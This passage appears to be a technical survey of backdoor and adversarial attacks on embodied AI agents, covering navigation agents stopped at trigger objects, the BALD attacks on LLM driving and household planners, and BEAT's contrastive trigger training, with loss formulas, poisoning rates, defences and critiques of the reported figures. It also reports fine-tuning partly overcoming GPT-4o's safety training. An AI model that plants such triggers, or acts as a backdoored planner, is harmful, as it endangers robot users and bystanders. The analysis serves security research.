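Suppose clean features originally had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the anchor a. The constant encoder replaces them all with a, so each new feature has a similarity of 0.2 to its old value, and the Consistency Loss is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The table compares this encoder with two others, using invented similarities and weighting both losses equally.

| Encoder | Triggered view and anchor | Clean view and its old feature | Anchor Loss | Consistency Loss | Sum |
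|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Separates the two kinds of view | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Leaving the encoder alone and collapsing it both cost 0.8. Only an encoder that treats triggered and clean views differently gets a low total.

The collapse also occurred in experiments when He and colleagues added the Anchor Loss without the Consistency Loss. Attack success fell from 75% to 2%, and clean success fell to 40.05%. In their plots, clean and triggered features both clustered around the anchor.

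The figure is only 2%, even though the agent gets a "Stop"-like feature from every view, because imitation learning comes after this pretraining. The policy learns what to do with whatever features it receives, and most of the examples near the anchor now carry a label for moving on. The agent is in much the same position as the one with a blind encoder in the 20/80 calculation, which always went forward. Some useful differences between views must have survived, since the agent still completed two fifths of its routes.

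With the Consistency Loss added, attack success rose to 100% and clean success returned to 56.04%. In the t-SNE plots, the clean features were now near their original positions and the triggered features were near the anchor, with a gap between them. The plots give only a rough idea of how well the encoder separates clean and triggered views, because distances in a t-SNE plot are unreliable and He and colleagues publish no cosine similarities.

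### Keeping the rule through reinforcement learning

An ordinary navigation reward penalises early stops, so reinforcement learning can undo the rule the agent learned by imitation, to stop at the chosen object. He et al. found that training with this reward lowered attack success from 100% to 73%, while clean success rose to 66.52%.

Their remedy is a Backdoor-aware Reward:

- π₊, a positive number, if the trigger is in view and the agent stops
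- π₋, a negative number, if the trigger is in view and the agent does anything else
- the ordinary navigation reward, if no trigger is in view

With this reward, attack success was 100% again and clean success was 66.18%.

The bonus and penalty are fixed, as in TrojDRL, so they must again be large enough to outweigh the reward the agent gives up by stopping. If the object is still visible from the next point, an agent that moves on risks a second penalty, which helps the attacker. It also helps that the agent already stops reliably when reinforcement learning begins.

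The following table gives the complete sequence for HAMT with the yoga ball. "Encoder losses" means the Anchor and Consistency Losses together.

| Training | Clean success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with ordinary labels | 56.09% | not reported |
| Imitation with See2Stop labels | 57.34% | 75% |
| See2Stop labels and Anchor Loss only | 40.05% | 2% |
| See2Stop labels and encoder losses | 56.04% | 100% |
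| The same, then reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward | 66.52% | 73% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the Backdoor-aware Reward | 66.18% | 100% |

The drop to 73% also matters to anyone who downloads an encoder or a partly trained agent and finishes training it without malicious intent. In this experiment, training with an ordinary reward weakened the backdoor but left most of it in place.

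### Other triggers, houses and instructions

He and colleagues repeated the complete attack with all three objects and with two digital triggers: a black-and-white patch and "sig", a striped pattern laid over the image. To use a digital trigger, an attacker must alter the agent's camera images while the agent is running. The researchers tested HAMT and RecBert with each trigger, after imitation learning alone and after imitation plus reinforcement learning. Attack success was 100% in all 20 combinations. Clean success after both training stages was as follows.

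| Trigger | HAMT | RecBert |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary agent) | 65.90% | 60.58% |
| Yoga ball | 66.18% | 61.11% |
| Wall painting | 65.15% | 59.54% |
| Door | 65.93% | 61.40% |
| Black-and-white patch | 65.01% | 60.37% |
| Sig | 63.81% | 59.60% |

The largest fall is 2.1 percentage points, for HAMT with the striped pattern. Differences of a point or less are probably not meaningful. The clean test leaves out the house that contains the trigger, but He and colleagues give only one baseline per agent for all the triggers, so the choice of houses alone could shift a figure slightly.

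The attack also worked with fewer poisoned examples than the main experiments used. At a poisoning rate of 5%, HAMT stopped at the ball in 100% of trials after imitation and 94% after reinforcement learning. At 10%, 15% and 20%, it stopped there in every trial at both stages. Clean success varied by less than one point across these poisoning rates. This fits the earlier calculation about partly blind encoders, in which the amount of poisoned data makes little difference once the trigger has a clearly distinct feature.

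The researchers tested the attack in more places by pasting the yoga ball at random points along the routes of 99 trials in houses the agent had not seen in training. The agent stopped in 97% of the trials. They also changed the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of the images, sometimes enough to visibly change the background colours. Attack success stayed at 100%, and clean success stayed above 60%.

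Changing the instructions had no effect either, and the agent stopped at the trigger every time with both sets tested. One set kept only the description of the destination. The other came from RxR, a second collection of routes with longer and more detailed instructions, and included ChatGPT rewordings in the same style.

The agent still stopped at the exercise ball in all trials where the altered instructions told it to keep moving. In one example, the original directions send the agent into a gym, out again and on to "the two giraffes", and the altered version adds that it should keep moving when it sees the ball. A user who noticed the strange behaviour could therefore not prevent it by adding such an instruction.

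It is less clear that the backdoor overrode an instruction the agent would otherwise have followed. In their experiments on HAMT, Yang and colleagues found that mentioning the attacked object in the directions had no significant effect, and they cite earlier work suggesting that navigation agents connect words to objects only weakly. Even without the backdoor, a remark about a ball may have little effect on HAMT.

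### How far the tests go

He et al. used teacher forcing to bring the agent to the trigger. The evaluator moves the agent along the correct route regardless of what the agent chooses, but still records the agent's choice at the trigger. (In training, the same term means giving a model the correct previous step in place of its own output.)

An agent that chooses its own route can go off course before it reaches the object. HAMT misses its destination in about a third of ordinary runs. If it left the route before the ball in 20 runs out of 100, even a perfect backdoor would stop it at the ball in only about 80. Teacher forcing also gives the agent the history of a correct route, which influences its choices. An attacker could compensate for wrong turns by putting the object in a hallway or beside the only entrance, where most routes pass.

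In the tests with the ball, the painting and the door, the agent chose between panoramic photographs taken at fixed points in real houses. He et al. describe these as tests in physical space. The objects were in the houses when they were photographed, and the test views show them from different angles and at different sizes. But the tests used no robot and did not include motion blur, a different camera or changes in daylight. The adjustments to colour and brightness cover only some of what would vary with a real robot.

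#### Fifty-two trials and perhaps four routes

The yoga-ball result comes from 52 trials. Twelve use human-written instructions, and the other 40 use ChatGPT rewordings. A reworded instruction sends the agent past the same ball on the same route, so it adds much less information than a new route would.

A confidence interval indicates how much this matters. If all n independent trials succeed, the lower end of the exact 95% interval for the success rate is the value p for which pⁿ = 0.025, which is 93% for 52 trials and 74% for 12.

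There are probably even fewer separate routes. R2R has three human instructions per route, so 12 instructions would cover four routes. The 40 rewordings then come to ten per route, and the same division works exactly for the other two objects.

| Trigger | Trials | Human instructions | Implied routes | Lower bound, all trials independent | Lower bound, only human instructions independent | Lower bound, only routes independent |
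|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga ball | 52 | 12 | 4 | 93% | 74% | 40% |
| Wall painting | 117 | 27 | 9 | 97% | 87% | 66% |
| Door | 104 | 24 | 8 | 97% | 86% | 63% |

The ablation figures fit the bounds based on routes surprisingly well, even though those bounds may seem too harsh. With See2Stop labels alone, the agent stopped in 75% of trials, or 39 of 52, which is exactly the number of trials on three routes with 13 instructions each. The 73% after ordinary reinforcement learning is 38 trials, one fewer. He and colleagues give no results by route, so this could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the agent stopped on three routes almost regardless of the wording and failed on the fourth, and the 27-point loss from ordinary reinforcement learning comes mainly from that one route. They also report no error bars or repeated training runs, which would show how much these figures vary by chance.

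Chance is still unlikely to explain the attack as a whole, which worked with three objects on an estimated 21 routes and for two different agents. In the 99 trials with a pasted ball, all of which used human-written instructions, there were 96 stops. If the trials were independent, that puts the lower bound on the stopping rate at about 91%. These trials have their own weakness, because the researchers inserted the ball in the same artificial way as in training. Together, the results make it very likely that the agents learned to stop at their triggers, but the exact rate for real objects remains rather uncertain.

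#### Discrepancies in the published figures

The paper gives two clean success rates for the ordinary HAMT agent after imitation learning, 55.51% in the main results and 56.09% in the ablation. The ablation row matches the main-results row for the agent with the yoga-ball backdoor on every navigation measure, so someone probably copied a row to the wrong place. Because the figures differ by only about half a point, the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the backdoor left ordinary navigation intact.

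The yoga-ball agent's reported navigation error, the average distance between where an agent stops and where it should have stopped, is strangely high. It is 5.85 metres, compared with 3.70 for ordinary HAMT after reinforcement learning and 3.81 and 3.79 for the agents with the painting and door backdoors, although the yoga-ball agent reaches its destination as often as the others. If its successful runs ended in the usual places, the third that failed would have to end on average more than six metres farther from the goal than usual. Its average path length is about the same as the ordinary agent's, so a misprint for 3.85 seems plausible. If the value is correct, the backdoor has a side effect that is not reflected in the success rate.

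#### Two missing controls

The clean tests do not directly measure false stops at objects that resemble the trigger. The training picture shows the particular object in the target house, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test with a second yoga ball. The door gives some indirect evidence. With the door as the trigger, clean success was 65.93%, practically the same as for the ordinary agent. Other houses have many doors, and an agent that stopped at all of them would rarely reach its destination, so the agent must distinguish its door from most others.

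Yoga balls are much rarer, so an agent could stop at every one it saw without visibly affecting its clean success rate. Leaving out the house with the trigger also hides any false stops at other objects in that house, which would be a user's most likely warning. An agent that stops at any yoga ball might even be useful to the attacker, who could then buy a ball anywhere and would not need a photograph from the target house.

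The appendix also lacks a control with an unrelated anchor. He and colleagues could have moved the triggered features towards the word "banana" or a random vector, keeping everything else the same. Without that comparison, the increase from 75% to 100% shows that making the features distinct helped, but not whether the meaning of "Stop" contributed.

He and colleagues also don't report how often a clean agent stops at the same points. Yang and colleagues measured this for HAMT on R2R instructions. Excluding routes that were supposed to end there, the unattacked agent stopped at the chosen point in 0.98% of test cases. The setting was different, with computer-rendered views of houses that HAMT had seen in training, but a clean agent would have to stop at these points far more often in He and colleagues' tests to account for even the 73%.

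### Stopping HAMT without touching its training

To attack HAMT, Yang and colleagues made adversarial objects by changing only the surface colours of furniture in 3D models of the houses. Rendering software let them calculate how each colour change would affect the agent's next action, so they could adjust the colours until "stop" became likely.

The researchers used chairs, cabinets, tables, plants, sofas and television monitors that were prominent enough to fill at least 40% of one of the 36 images in a panorama. They optimised each object on several routes that passed it, then tested it on a route and instruction not used in the optimisation. As in the backdoor tests, they first led the agent to the object.

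In these new cases the agent stopped immediately 75.98% of the time, compared with 0.98% with the original furniture. On the routes used for the optimisation, the rate was 98.28%. The attack was much weaker on RxR, where the stop rate rose only from 14.17% to 25.20%. Yang and colleagues suspect this is because an agent trained on RxR has seldom had reason to stop early. The attack needed a stop after four to six steps, but RxR routes take about 10.5 steps on average, compared with 6.1 in R2R.

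The 100% result that He and colleagues reported on RxR instructions does not show that a backdoor overcomes this habit, because their agent had trained on R2R's shorter routes. Yang and colleagues instead attacked an agent trained on RxR.

Yang and colleagues also optimised the altered furniture to send the agent along a different route, which the IPR Backdoor has never been shown to do. The agent ended at the attacker's destination in 21.61% of the R2R test cases, compared with 3.66% when the furniture was unaltered. It reached its proper destination in 53.85% of cases, down from 82.42%. For the IPR Backdoor, He and colleagues trained their agents only to stop, and they name this as the main limitation of their work.

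The two attacks need very different kinds of access:

| | IPR Backdoor, He and colleagues | Adversarial object, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The attacker trains it | The attacker has a copy of its weights |
| House | A photograph of one object, or a chance to place one | A 3D model of the house and control over an object's surface |
| Object | Ordinary | Optimised for one model and one place |
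| Houses in the test | Not seen in the agent's training | Seen in the agent's training |
| Stops at the object, R2R | 100% of 52 yoga-ball trials | 75.98% of test cases |

The last row is not an equal comparison, since the objects, images and houses differ. The difference in the access each attack requires is more important. An attacker has to plant a backdoor during training, but then needs nothing unusual in the room. The adversarial object works even if the model was trained honestly, so buying the model from a trustworthy developer would not prevent the attack. Yang and colleagues did not build a physical version, and they say their work does not settle whether the attack could be deployed in a real house.

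### The backdoor as a safeguard

He and colleagues suggest that the same technique could protect people. An owner might want a household robot to halt before it enters a bedroom or a room full of valuables, whatever instructions it gets. Training the robot to stop at an object placed at the entrance would do this, and the robot would still work normally elsewhere. Yang and colleagues similarly say that their adversarial objects could create no-go zones if anyone managed to deploy them.

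Protection lasts only while the agent can see the object. A burglar can remove or cover a yoga ball, and a family member can do the same by accident. The agent also stops only after the object comes into view. By then it may already be inside the private room, where its camera keeps running. The tests don't measure whether the agent stops before a boundary.

A legitimate user would have trouble overriding the rule, because the agent stopped even when the directions told it to continue past the ball. That would be a serious fault if the robot had to enter the bedroom to help someone who had fallen. Anyone who learned the trigger could also use the same object to halt the robot in the kitchen. Later training could weaken the protection without anyone noticing, as ordinary reinforcement learning weakened the attack.

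He and colleagues propose defenses against such backdoors, including controlling who may place objects in a building and removing objects that don't belong there. An owner who relied on the protective version would also need to control the building's objects, to keep the trigger in place. These measures would do little against an attacker who had chosen a door as the trigger, because the door belongs there.

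An ordinary software rule looks better for most of these purposes. If the robot has a map, a separate program can block any move into a marked room. The owner can read that rule, test it and turn it off in an emergency, none of which is easy with a response trained into a neural network's weights.

### Navigation agents built on large models

Since 2024, many researchers have moved on to navigation agents that use a large language model or vision-language model to choose where to go. Most attacks on these agents have taken other forms. *BadNAVer* (2025) tests whether malicious instructions can jailbreak them, and reports harmful navigation both in simulation and on a real robot. It also criticises earlier backdoor and adversarial work on navigation for using few triggers and a narrow range of harmful behaviour. That criticism fairly describes the attack in this section, which used three objects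 as triggers and one action.

*PINA* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) attacks language-model navigators through prompt injection, which inserts hostile text into the model's input. The paper reports an average success rate of 87.5% on indoor and outdoor agents. Like a jailbreak, prompt injection does not change the model itself.

*AdvNav* (2026) is more useful for comparison with the older agents because it applies one attack to both generations. The attack disturbs the agent's camera images throughout a run and requires observing only the agent's behaviour, not the model's internals. It succeeded in 49.70% of cases on HAMT. On MapGPT, a navigation agent that prompts a large model, it succeeded in 65.96% of cases with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. Using a larger model evidently did not protect against these disturbances. However, they aim to disrupt navigation and do not plant a rule in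 the model, so the success rates don't measure how easily someone could train a backdoor into the same agents.

*VIRUS* uses the word "backdoor" for an attack on agents that search for objects with the help of vision-language models. The attack falls outside the definition of a backdoor used here because it involves no training and so plants nothing in the model's weights. Two triggers together activate the attack, which then corrupts the record of the surroundings that the agent updates as it moves. The false information stays in this memory and traps the agent in later steps.

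None of these four papers repeats the IPR Backdoor on a large-model navigator. Such a test would be informative because the method depends on how the older agents are trained. Their policy trains on the altered encoder's features and then goes through reinforcement learning with a reward the attacker can change. An agent like MapGPT can use a model that its operator reaches only through prompts, so an attacker has no comparable training stage to exploit unless they supply the model itself. The closest later work is on a different task. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned vision-language planners to respond to an object in view, and their attacker also publishes the finished model for others to download.

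## Vision-language planners that switch to the attacker's goal

He et al. trained their navigation agents with a backdoor that had a single target action, stopping. An attacker can do more with a planner, because each of the planner's choices is a whole skill, such as "pick up the knife".

The planner generates its choice as text, one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In one of the two simulators that Zhan and colleagues used for *BEAT*, the model describes the current image, writes some reasoning and then gives a single command. A model trained to respond to a knife by writing that a special rule now applies is likely to continue with a command to grasp the knife.

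That text also goes into the next prompt, together with the result and the name of whatever the robot is holding. So after the robot picks up a knife, the next prompt includes that fact and the reason for it. The other simulator's prompt also encourages the model to follow its previous plan while that plan is working. The planner then continues the attack using its ordinary ability to finish a task, even when the trigger is out of view.

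### BALD and agents that read about their surroundings

Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, planted backdoors in language models that drive cars or run household robots. These models read a written description of the scene and do not process images. As in *BEAT*, the attacker fine-tunes a model and publishes it for others to download. The framework, called BALD, includes three attacks with different triggers:

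- The word attack uses a rare phrase in the prompt, which someone has to insert while the system is running.
- The scenario attack uses a situation, such as a grey rubbish bin in the road. The attacker can set this up physically without touching the system.
- The knowledge attack targets agents that look up notes on similar situations before they decide. The attacker adds a note that is factually correct but contains the rare phrase. An agent that meets a matching situation retrieves the note, and the phrase triggers the backdoor.

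Jiao and colleagues tested the attacks on two driving tasks. In a highway simulator, the model had to choose the lane with more time before a collision, and the attack made it choose the wrong one. The other task used written descriptions of real street scenes from the nuScenes dataset, and the attack made the car accelerate towards an obstacle. A false alarm occurs when the backdoor activates in a scene that resembles the trigger scenario but should lead to normal driving.

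| Attack | Model | Attack success, highway | False alarms, highway | Attack success, streets | False alarms, streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | All three | 100% | not measured | 100% | not measured |
| Scenario | GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 13.1% | 78.0% | 12.0% |
| Scenario | LLaMA2 | 74.2% | 22.6% | 86.0% | 16.0% |
| Scenario | PaLM2 | 100% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 2.0% |
| Knowledge | GPT-3.5 | 100% | not measured | 35.5% | not measured |
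| Knowledge | LLaMA2 | 96.8% | not measured | 35.5% | not measured |
| Knowledge | PaLM2 | 95.2% | not measured | 35.5% | not measured |

With the word attack, accuracy in normal driving stayed within four points of a harmlessly fine-tuned model's in every case. The scenario attack did more damage, lowering GPT-3.5's accuracy on the highway from 100% to 78%.

The three figures are all 35.5%, or 11 of 31 test scenes, because all three models used the same lookup step. The attack succeeded whenever the agent retrieved the poisoned note, but a grey bin was too common a detail to trigger retrieval reliably. For the highway scenes, Jiao and colleagues used a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, which matched far more often.

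The paper's abstract reports success rates above 65% and up to 90% for the scenario attack, but the results range from 36% to 100%, with an average of 78%. Both extremes come from PaLM2, where the attack succeeded 100% of the time on the highway and 36% on the streets. The backdoor also activated by mistake in 42% of the similar highway scenes, but seldom did so on the streets.

In the household tests, the model wrote a short program for each of ten tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, and the attacker's goal was to get a knife placed on the bed. The word and knowledge attacks succeeded every time. Without a trigger, the models with these backdoors completed 47% and 40% of tasks, respectively, compared with 40% for a model fine-tuned without a backdoor. That model's results varied by 17 points between runs, so these differences are too small to be meaningful.

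The scenario attack succeeded in 85% of cases. Its trigger was any task in the kitchen. Because six of the ten tasks would have triggered it, Jiao and colleagues measured its clean success on 19 other tasks, so the 67% they found is not comparable with the other figures.

In one example of this attack, the instruction is to put a dish in the sink, and the model writes a correct program for it. The planted behaviour starts with a one-sentence comment, in which the model notes that the plan went through the kitchen and cites an invented rule. The model then adds commands that use ordinary household skills to fetch a knife and put it on the bed.

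### Teaching a planner to respond to an object

Zhan and colleagues presented *BEAT* at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their planners see the scene through a camera, and the trigger is an ordinary object. Let q be the user's instruction, hₜ the written record up to step t, and vₜ the current image. The first step at which the trigger is visible is t̂. The attacker wants the planner to choose its next action from

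- π_normal(a | q, hₜ, vₜ), if t < t̂
- π_attack(a | q, hₜ, vₜ), if t ≥ t̂

The switch lasts for the rest of the task. The model does not store t̂, so once the object is out of view, the model has to infer from the written record that the switch has happened. The formula describes the attacker's goal, which the trained model can only approximate.

#### The demonstrations

To collect examples of normal behaviour, Zhan and colleagues ran several existing vision-language models in homes without the trigger object and kept only the successful runs. To collect examples of the attack, they placed the object somewhere plausible and let a model work on its task until the object came into view. A simple rule-based program then took over and carried out the attacker's plan. From these runs, the training set includes only the steps after the program took over.

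In the OmniGibson simulator, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the attacker's goal was to put it on the sofa. The planner chose from 20 fairly basic actions, and the goal typically took at least six steps. In EB-ALFRED, a benchmark built on the AI2-THOR simulator, the goal was to pick up a vase and drop it on the floor. Each of EB-ALFRED's eight skill types does more in one step than an OmniGibson action. The 156 attack demonstrations in OmniGibson average about ten steps, and the 733 in EB-ALFRED average just over two, so OmniGibson is the better test of whether one planted decision can lead to a long sequence of actions. Successful attacks took nine steps on average.

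In the first training stage, the model imitates both sets of demonstrations, which is label poisoning with a longer target. The results were poor, with one model activating the backdoor in 81.3% of EB-ALFRED runs that contained no vase.

#### Why an object is harder to learn than a patch

A digital patch has the same pixels in the same place every time, so the model can respond to one fixed pattern, whereas a knife looks different as the planner moves and its angle and distance change. The knife may also be partly behind a bowl when it first comes into view. The model has to respond to the knife in all of these views but not to a spoon in the same light.

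Objects also tend to appear in particular surroundings. The attack demonstrations show knives on kitchen and living-room tables, while the normal ones come from other scenes and tasks. A model that responds to cluttered tables could fit much of this data without relying on the knife. That would explain the false activations, although Zhan and colleagues didn't test which cues the model used.

An attacker who controls the image encoder can make the trigger object easier to detect by changing how the encoder represents it, as He and colleagues did. Zhan and colleagues left the image encoder of their two open models unchanged and trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, so the encoder's existing features must already have distinguished most scenes with the object from scenes without it. A common household object is a good trigger because image encoders learn about such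 objects from captioned photographs.

### Contrastive trigger learning

The second stage removes the misleading cues by pairing inputs that differ only in whether the object is present. For each attack demonstration, Zhan and colleagues take the image in which the object first appears. They then delete the object from the simulated scene and replay the same actions to produce a matching image with an identical written record. An ordinary model supplies the harmless action for the second image.

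Contrastive trigger learning treats each pair as two preferences. Without the knife, the model should prefer the harmless action, and with it, the attack action. Write w for the preferred action, l for the other one, π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen copy from the end of the first stage. For each image, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β ln [π(l) / π_ref(l)] ) − α ln π(w) / |w|

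All the probabilities depend on the instruction, record and image. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. |w| is the number of tokens in the preferred action, and α and β are constants. The first term comes from direct preference optimisation, a common method for training chatbots on human preferences.

Suppose the instruction is to clean the room, and the model is choosing between a harmless command, "move to the table", and the attack command, "grasp the knife". After the first stage, it gives the harmless command a probability of 0.6 when the image has no knife and 0.4 when it has one, and the attack command gets the rest. Take β = 1. At the start of the second stage, π equals π_ref, so the bracket is zero and the first term is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for each image.

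Now suppose training raises the probability of the right command to 0.95 in both cases. Without the knife, the harmless command is 0.95/0.6 = 1.58 times as likely as before, and the attack command is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125 times as likely. The bracketed expression is ln 1.58 − ln 0.125 = 2.54, and the first term is −ln σ(2.54) = 0.08. With the knife, the commands swap roles, so the result is the same.

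| Model after training | Knife absent | Knife present | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Harmless command at 0.95 in both images | 0.08 | 3.38 | 3.46 |
| Attack command at 0.95 in both images | 3.38 | 0.08 | 3.46 |
| Right command at 0.95 in each image | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A model that ignores the image has a loss of at least 1.83 here, which is higher than its starting loss. The model can reduce its loss only by using the knife, which is the difference between the two images.

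The second term in the loss is necessary because the first only compares how much the probabilities of the two commands change. If the harmless command fell from 0.6 to 0.06 and the attack command from 0.4 to 0.004, the first term would be only 0.10, even though the model would now usually write something else. The second term penalises this, since it is 2.81 (−ln 0.06) when the harmless command has a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.05 (−ln 0.95) at a probability of 0.95. Zhan and colleagues also mix in ordinary demonstrations to preserve the skills from the first stage, and apply only the second term to them.

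### How well the planners switched

Each test set contained 100 scenarios with the trigger object and 100 without it. In the table, "mixed" means the first training stage alone, and "BEAT" means both stages. The last column gives F1, which combines the share of activations that were correct with the share of triggers the model responded to. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Simulator | Clean success: harmless training / mixed / BEAT | Attack success: mixed / BEAT | False triggering: mixed / BEAT | F1: mixed / BEAT |
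|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | OmniGibson | 17% / 10% / 18% | 47.6% / 77.9% | 7.0% / 0% | 0.713 / 0.923 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | EB-ALFRED | 32% / 17% / 34% | 40.2% / 59.2% | 22.5% / 0% | 0.667 / 0.721 |
| InternVL3 8B | OmniGibson | 19% / 11% / 23% | 46.5% / 74.1% | 50.0% / 0% | 0.562 / 0.951 |
| InternVL3 8B | EB-ALFRED | 24% / 16% / 26% | 69.0% / 80.8% | 81.3% / 0% | 0.655 / 0.872 |
| GPT-4o | OmniGibson | 27% / 23% / not tested | 32.4% / not tested | 10.0% / not tested | 0.517 / not tested |
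| GPT-4o | EB-ALFRED | 36% / 14% / not tested | 55.8% / not tested | 19.5% / not tested | 0.663 / not tested |

The headline attack success rate of "up to 80%" is InternVL3's result on EB-ALFRED. The gain of "up to 39%" in activation accuracy matches the same model's rise in F1 from 0.562 to 0.951 on OmniGibson, so it is a difference of 39 points in F1. Contrastive training made the most difference when attack demonstrations were scarce. With one demonstration for every ten normal examples, it raised Qwen2-VL's attack success more than fivefold.

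OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer preference training with images, so Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only by imitation. At first the attack success rate was zero in both simulators, even with as many attack examples as normal ones. They attribute this to the model's safety training. Further fine-tuning only partly overcame this resistance.

They also suggest that contrastive training can improve normal performance, but gains of one to four tasks out of 100 over harmless training are too small to support that. The results do show that the second stage repaired the damage done by the first.

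A planner could recognise the trigger and still fail to carry out the attacker's plan. When Zhan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, Qwen2-VL recognised the knife with an F1 of up to 0.993, but its attack success was at most 67.6% and its clean success fell to 3–4%. When the full method failed on EB-ALFRED, it was usually because the planner did not react to a small or partly hidden vase. In OmniGibson, the planner often reacted correctly but then failed to reach or grasp the knife.

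#### Runs that may be missing from the rates

With 100 scenarios, every success rate should be a whole-number percentage. The clean success rates are whole numbers, but most of the attack success rates aren't. The most likely explanation is that Zhan and colleagues left out some runs, perhaps those in which the planner never saw the object. If so, 77.9% is the success rate once the planner has found the knife, and an attacker who just left a knife in a house would succeed less often. Teacher forcing in the yoga-ball tests had a similar effect.

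Zhan and colleagues also put knives in five unlikely settings, including a bathroom, a garden and a supermarket, and gave the planner 27 tasks there. The backdoor activated in 92.3% of them, although that percentage matches 24 out of 26 and no whole number out of 27. Even so, the result is good evidence that the model had learned to respond to the knife and not just to kitchens. The percentage counts only activations, not how often the knife reached the sofa.

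OmniGibson also made recognition easier by drawing numbered boxes around relevant objects in the camera image, including the knife. A real camera would not add these boxes. EB-ALFRED doesn't have them either, and Qwen2-VL's F1 was much lower there. All of these tests took place in simulation, but *TrojanRobot*, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes, attacked physical robots. It put a backdoored vision-language model into the perception part of a modular system, so the robot's planner received false information about the scene.

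### Counting activations that nobody triggered

Zhan and colleagues measured the false triggering rate by checking the planner's answers in trigger-free runs for the backdoor's reasoning, such as "I see a knife in the environment, which satisfies the KNIFE law" when the home had no knife.

The usual measures, attack success rate and clean success rate, don't reliably reveal that a backdoor activates without its trigger. After mixed training, InternVL3 had an attack success rate of 69% on EB-ALFRED and a clean success rate of 16%, only eight points below that of the harmlessly trained model. Yet the backdoor activated in four out of five runs without a vase. The harmlessly trained model already failed three quarters of its tasks, so the clean success rate could not fall far.

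In BALD, Jiao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on trigger scenarios without any near misses for contrast. Attack success on the street scenes was 94%, but the false alarm rate was 96%, because the model had learned to accelerate in street scenes of that kind whether or not the bin was there. Training with near misses and a different style of reasoning for each case lowered attack success to 78% and the false alarm rate to 12%.

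Triggers are rare in use, so false activations can outnumber completed attacks even when the false triggering rate is low. If a robot carried out 1,000 tasks without the trigger and ten with it, then at the rates for Qwen2-VL after mixed training in OmniGibson, the backdoor would activate by mistake about 70 times and the robot would complete the attack about five times. The owner would probably notice the false activations, and people nearby would face a danger the attacker had not chosen.

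Zhan and colleagues' rate of 0% comes from 100 runs without a false activation, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%. They also did not report a separate test with similar objects, such as a letter opener in place of the knife. *StepTrigger* suggests that inputs resembling the trigger are a harder test. Its trigger is the pattern of foot pressure when a simulated four-legged robot walks over a patch of small stones, and its planner then directs the robot towards a stand-in for a person. The planner behaved normally in 98.75% of ordinary cases but in only 92.50% of cases with misleading contact, such as a collision with a wall. It responded to the real trigger in 76.25% of cases.

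A knife is also a strange choice of trigger for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Most kitchens contain one, so even a planner that recognised knives perfectly would switch to the attacker's goal as soon as it saw one in an ordinary home, and this would not count as a false activation. Multiple vases of different designs, or only part of a vase, also activated the backdoor on EB-ALFRED.

### Defences that the two studies tried

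In both threat models the attacker controls fine-tuning, so a user can act only on the finished model or its inputs. Zhan and colleagues tried three measures on their own attack:

- An added instruction not to carry out harmful actions lowered attack success in OmniGibson from 77.9% to 64.7%.
- Activation clustering, which sorts the model's internal features into two groups in the hope that one will contain the attacks, caught 45% of backdoor actions and wrongly flagged 35% of normal ones. That is only slightly better than guessing.
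- Further fine-tuning on harmless demonstrations brought attack success down to 0% after a small number of steps.

They consider the last measure impractical for many users because of the computing power it needs. This seems too pessimistic for the open models, since the attacker trained only a small set of added weights and a defender could do the same. Collecting enough successful demonstrations may be the greater obstacle.

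Harmless fine-tuning did less against BALD's word attack. Jiao and colleagues found that it reduced the attack's success from 100% to 58%. The models, triggers and amounts of training all differ, so the two results don't show which kind of backdoor is easier to remove. Training on triggered inputs with correct answers eliminated the word attack, but the defender has to know the trigger first. Deleting the ten most unusual words from each prompt cut the attack's success to 24%, but it also lowered accuracy by ten points and increased the running time about eightfold. This filter hardly affected the scenario attack, which uses no unusual words.

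### VIRUS and the meaning of "backdoor"

*VIRUS* (ICML 2026) calls its attack on the stored record of an object-searching agent a "training-free backdoor". The agent adds a vision-language model's reports to this record without checking whether they are genuine, and the attack prevents the agent's usual self-correction from removing the false information.

Some researchers would accept the word "backdoor" here. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) models a backdoor as a disturbance that enters one stage of an agent's work, such as its memory, and persists through later updates. By that account, an attack counts as a backdoor if the agent behaves normally until a trigger appears and then does what the attacker wants. Jiao and colleagues also call an earlier method, BadChain, a backdoor attack, although it only puts malicious examples in the prompt. BadChain succeeded in at most 48.4% of their driving tests.

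*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by the part of the system that the attacker corrupts first. It assigns a backdoor implanted in training to the supply of models and data, even if the trigger is a word or an object. It treats memory and the agent's picture of the world as separate entry points, which have been studied less.

This distinction is more useful for defence. A user can remove BEAT's rule by replacing or retraining the model, but not by clearing the robot's memory. *VIRUS* reports high success across various agents and vision-language models, which suggests that the attack exploits how the agents update their records. If so, replacing one clean model with another would not help, but checking each update or restoring an earlier record might.

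*VIRUS* describes an attack that relies on what it calls an irreversible state update operator. Whether the attack is a backdoor may depend on how that operator gets into the agent. If an attacker has to install it in the agent's software beforehand, the agent contains hidden code that the trigger activates, which fits the older sense of "backdoor". If the attacker only supplies misleading images and instructions, the attack is closer to an adversarial input with lasting effects.

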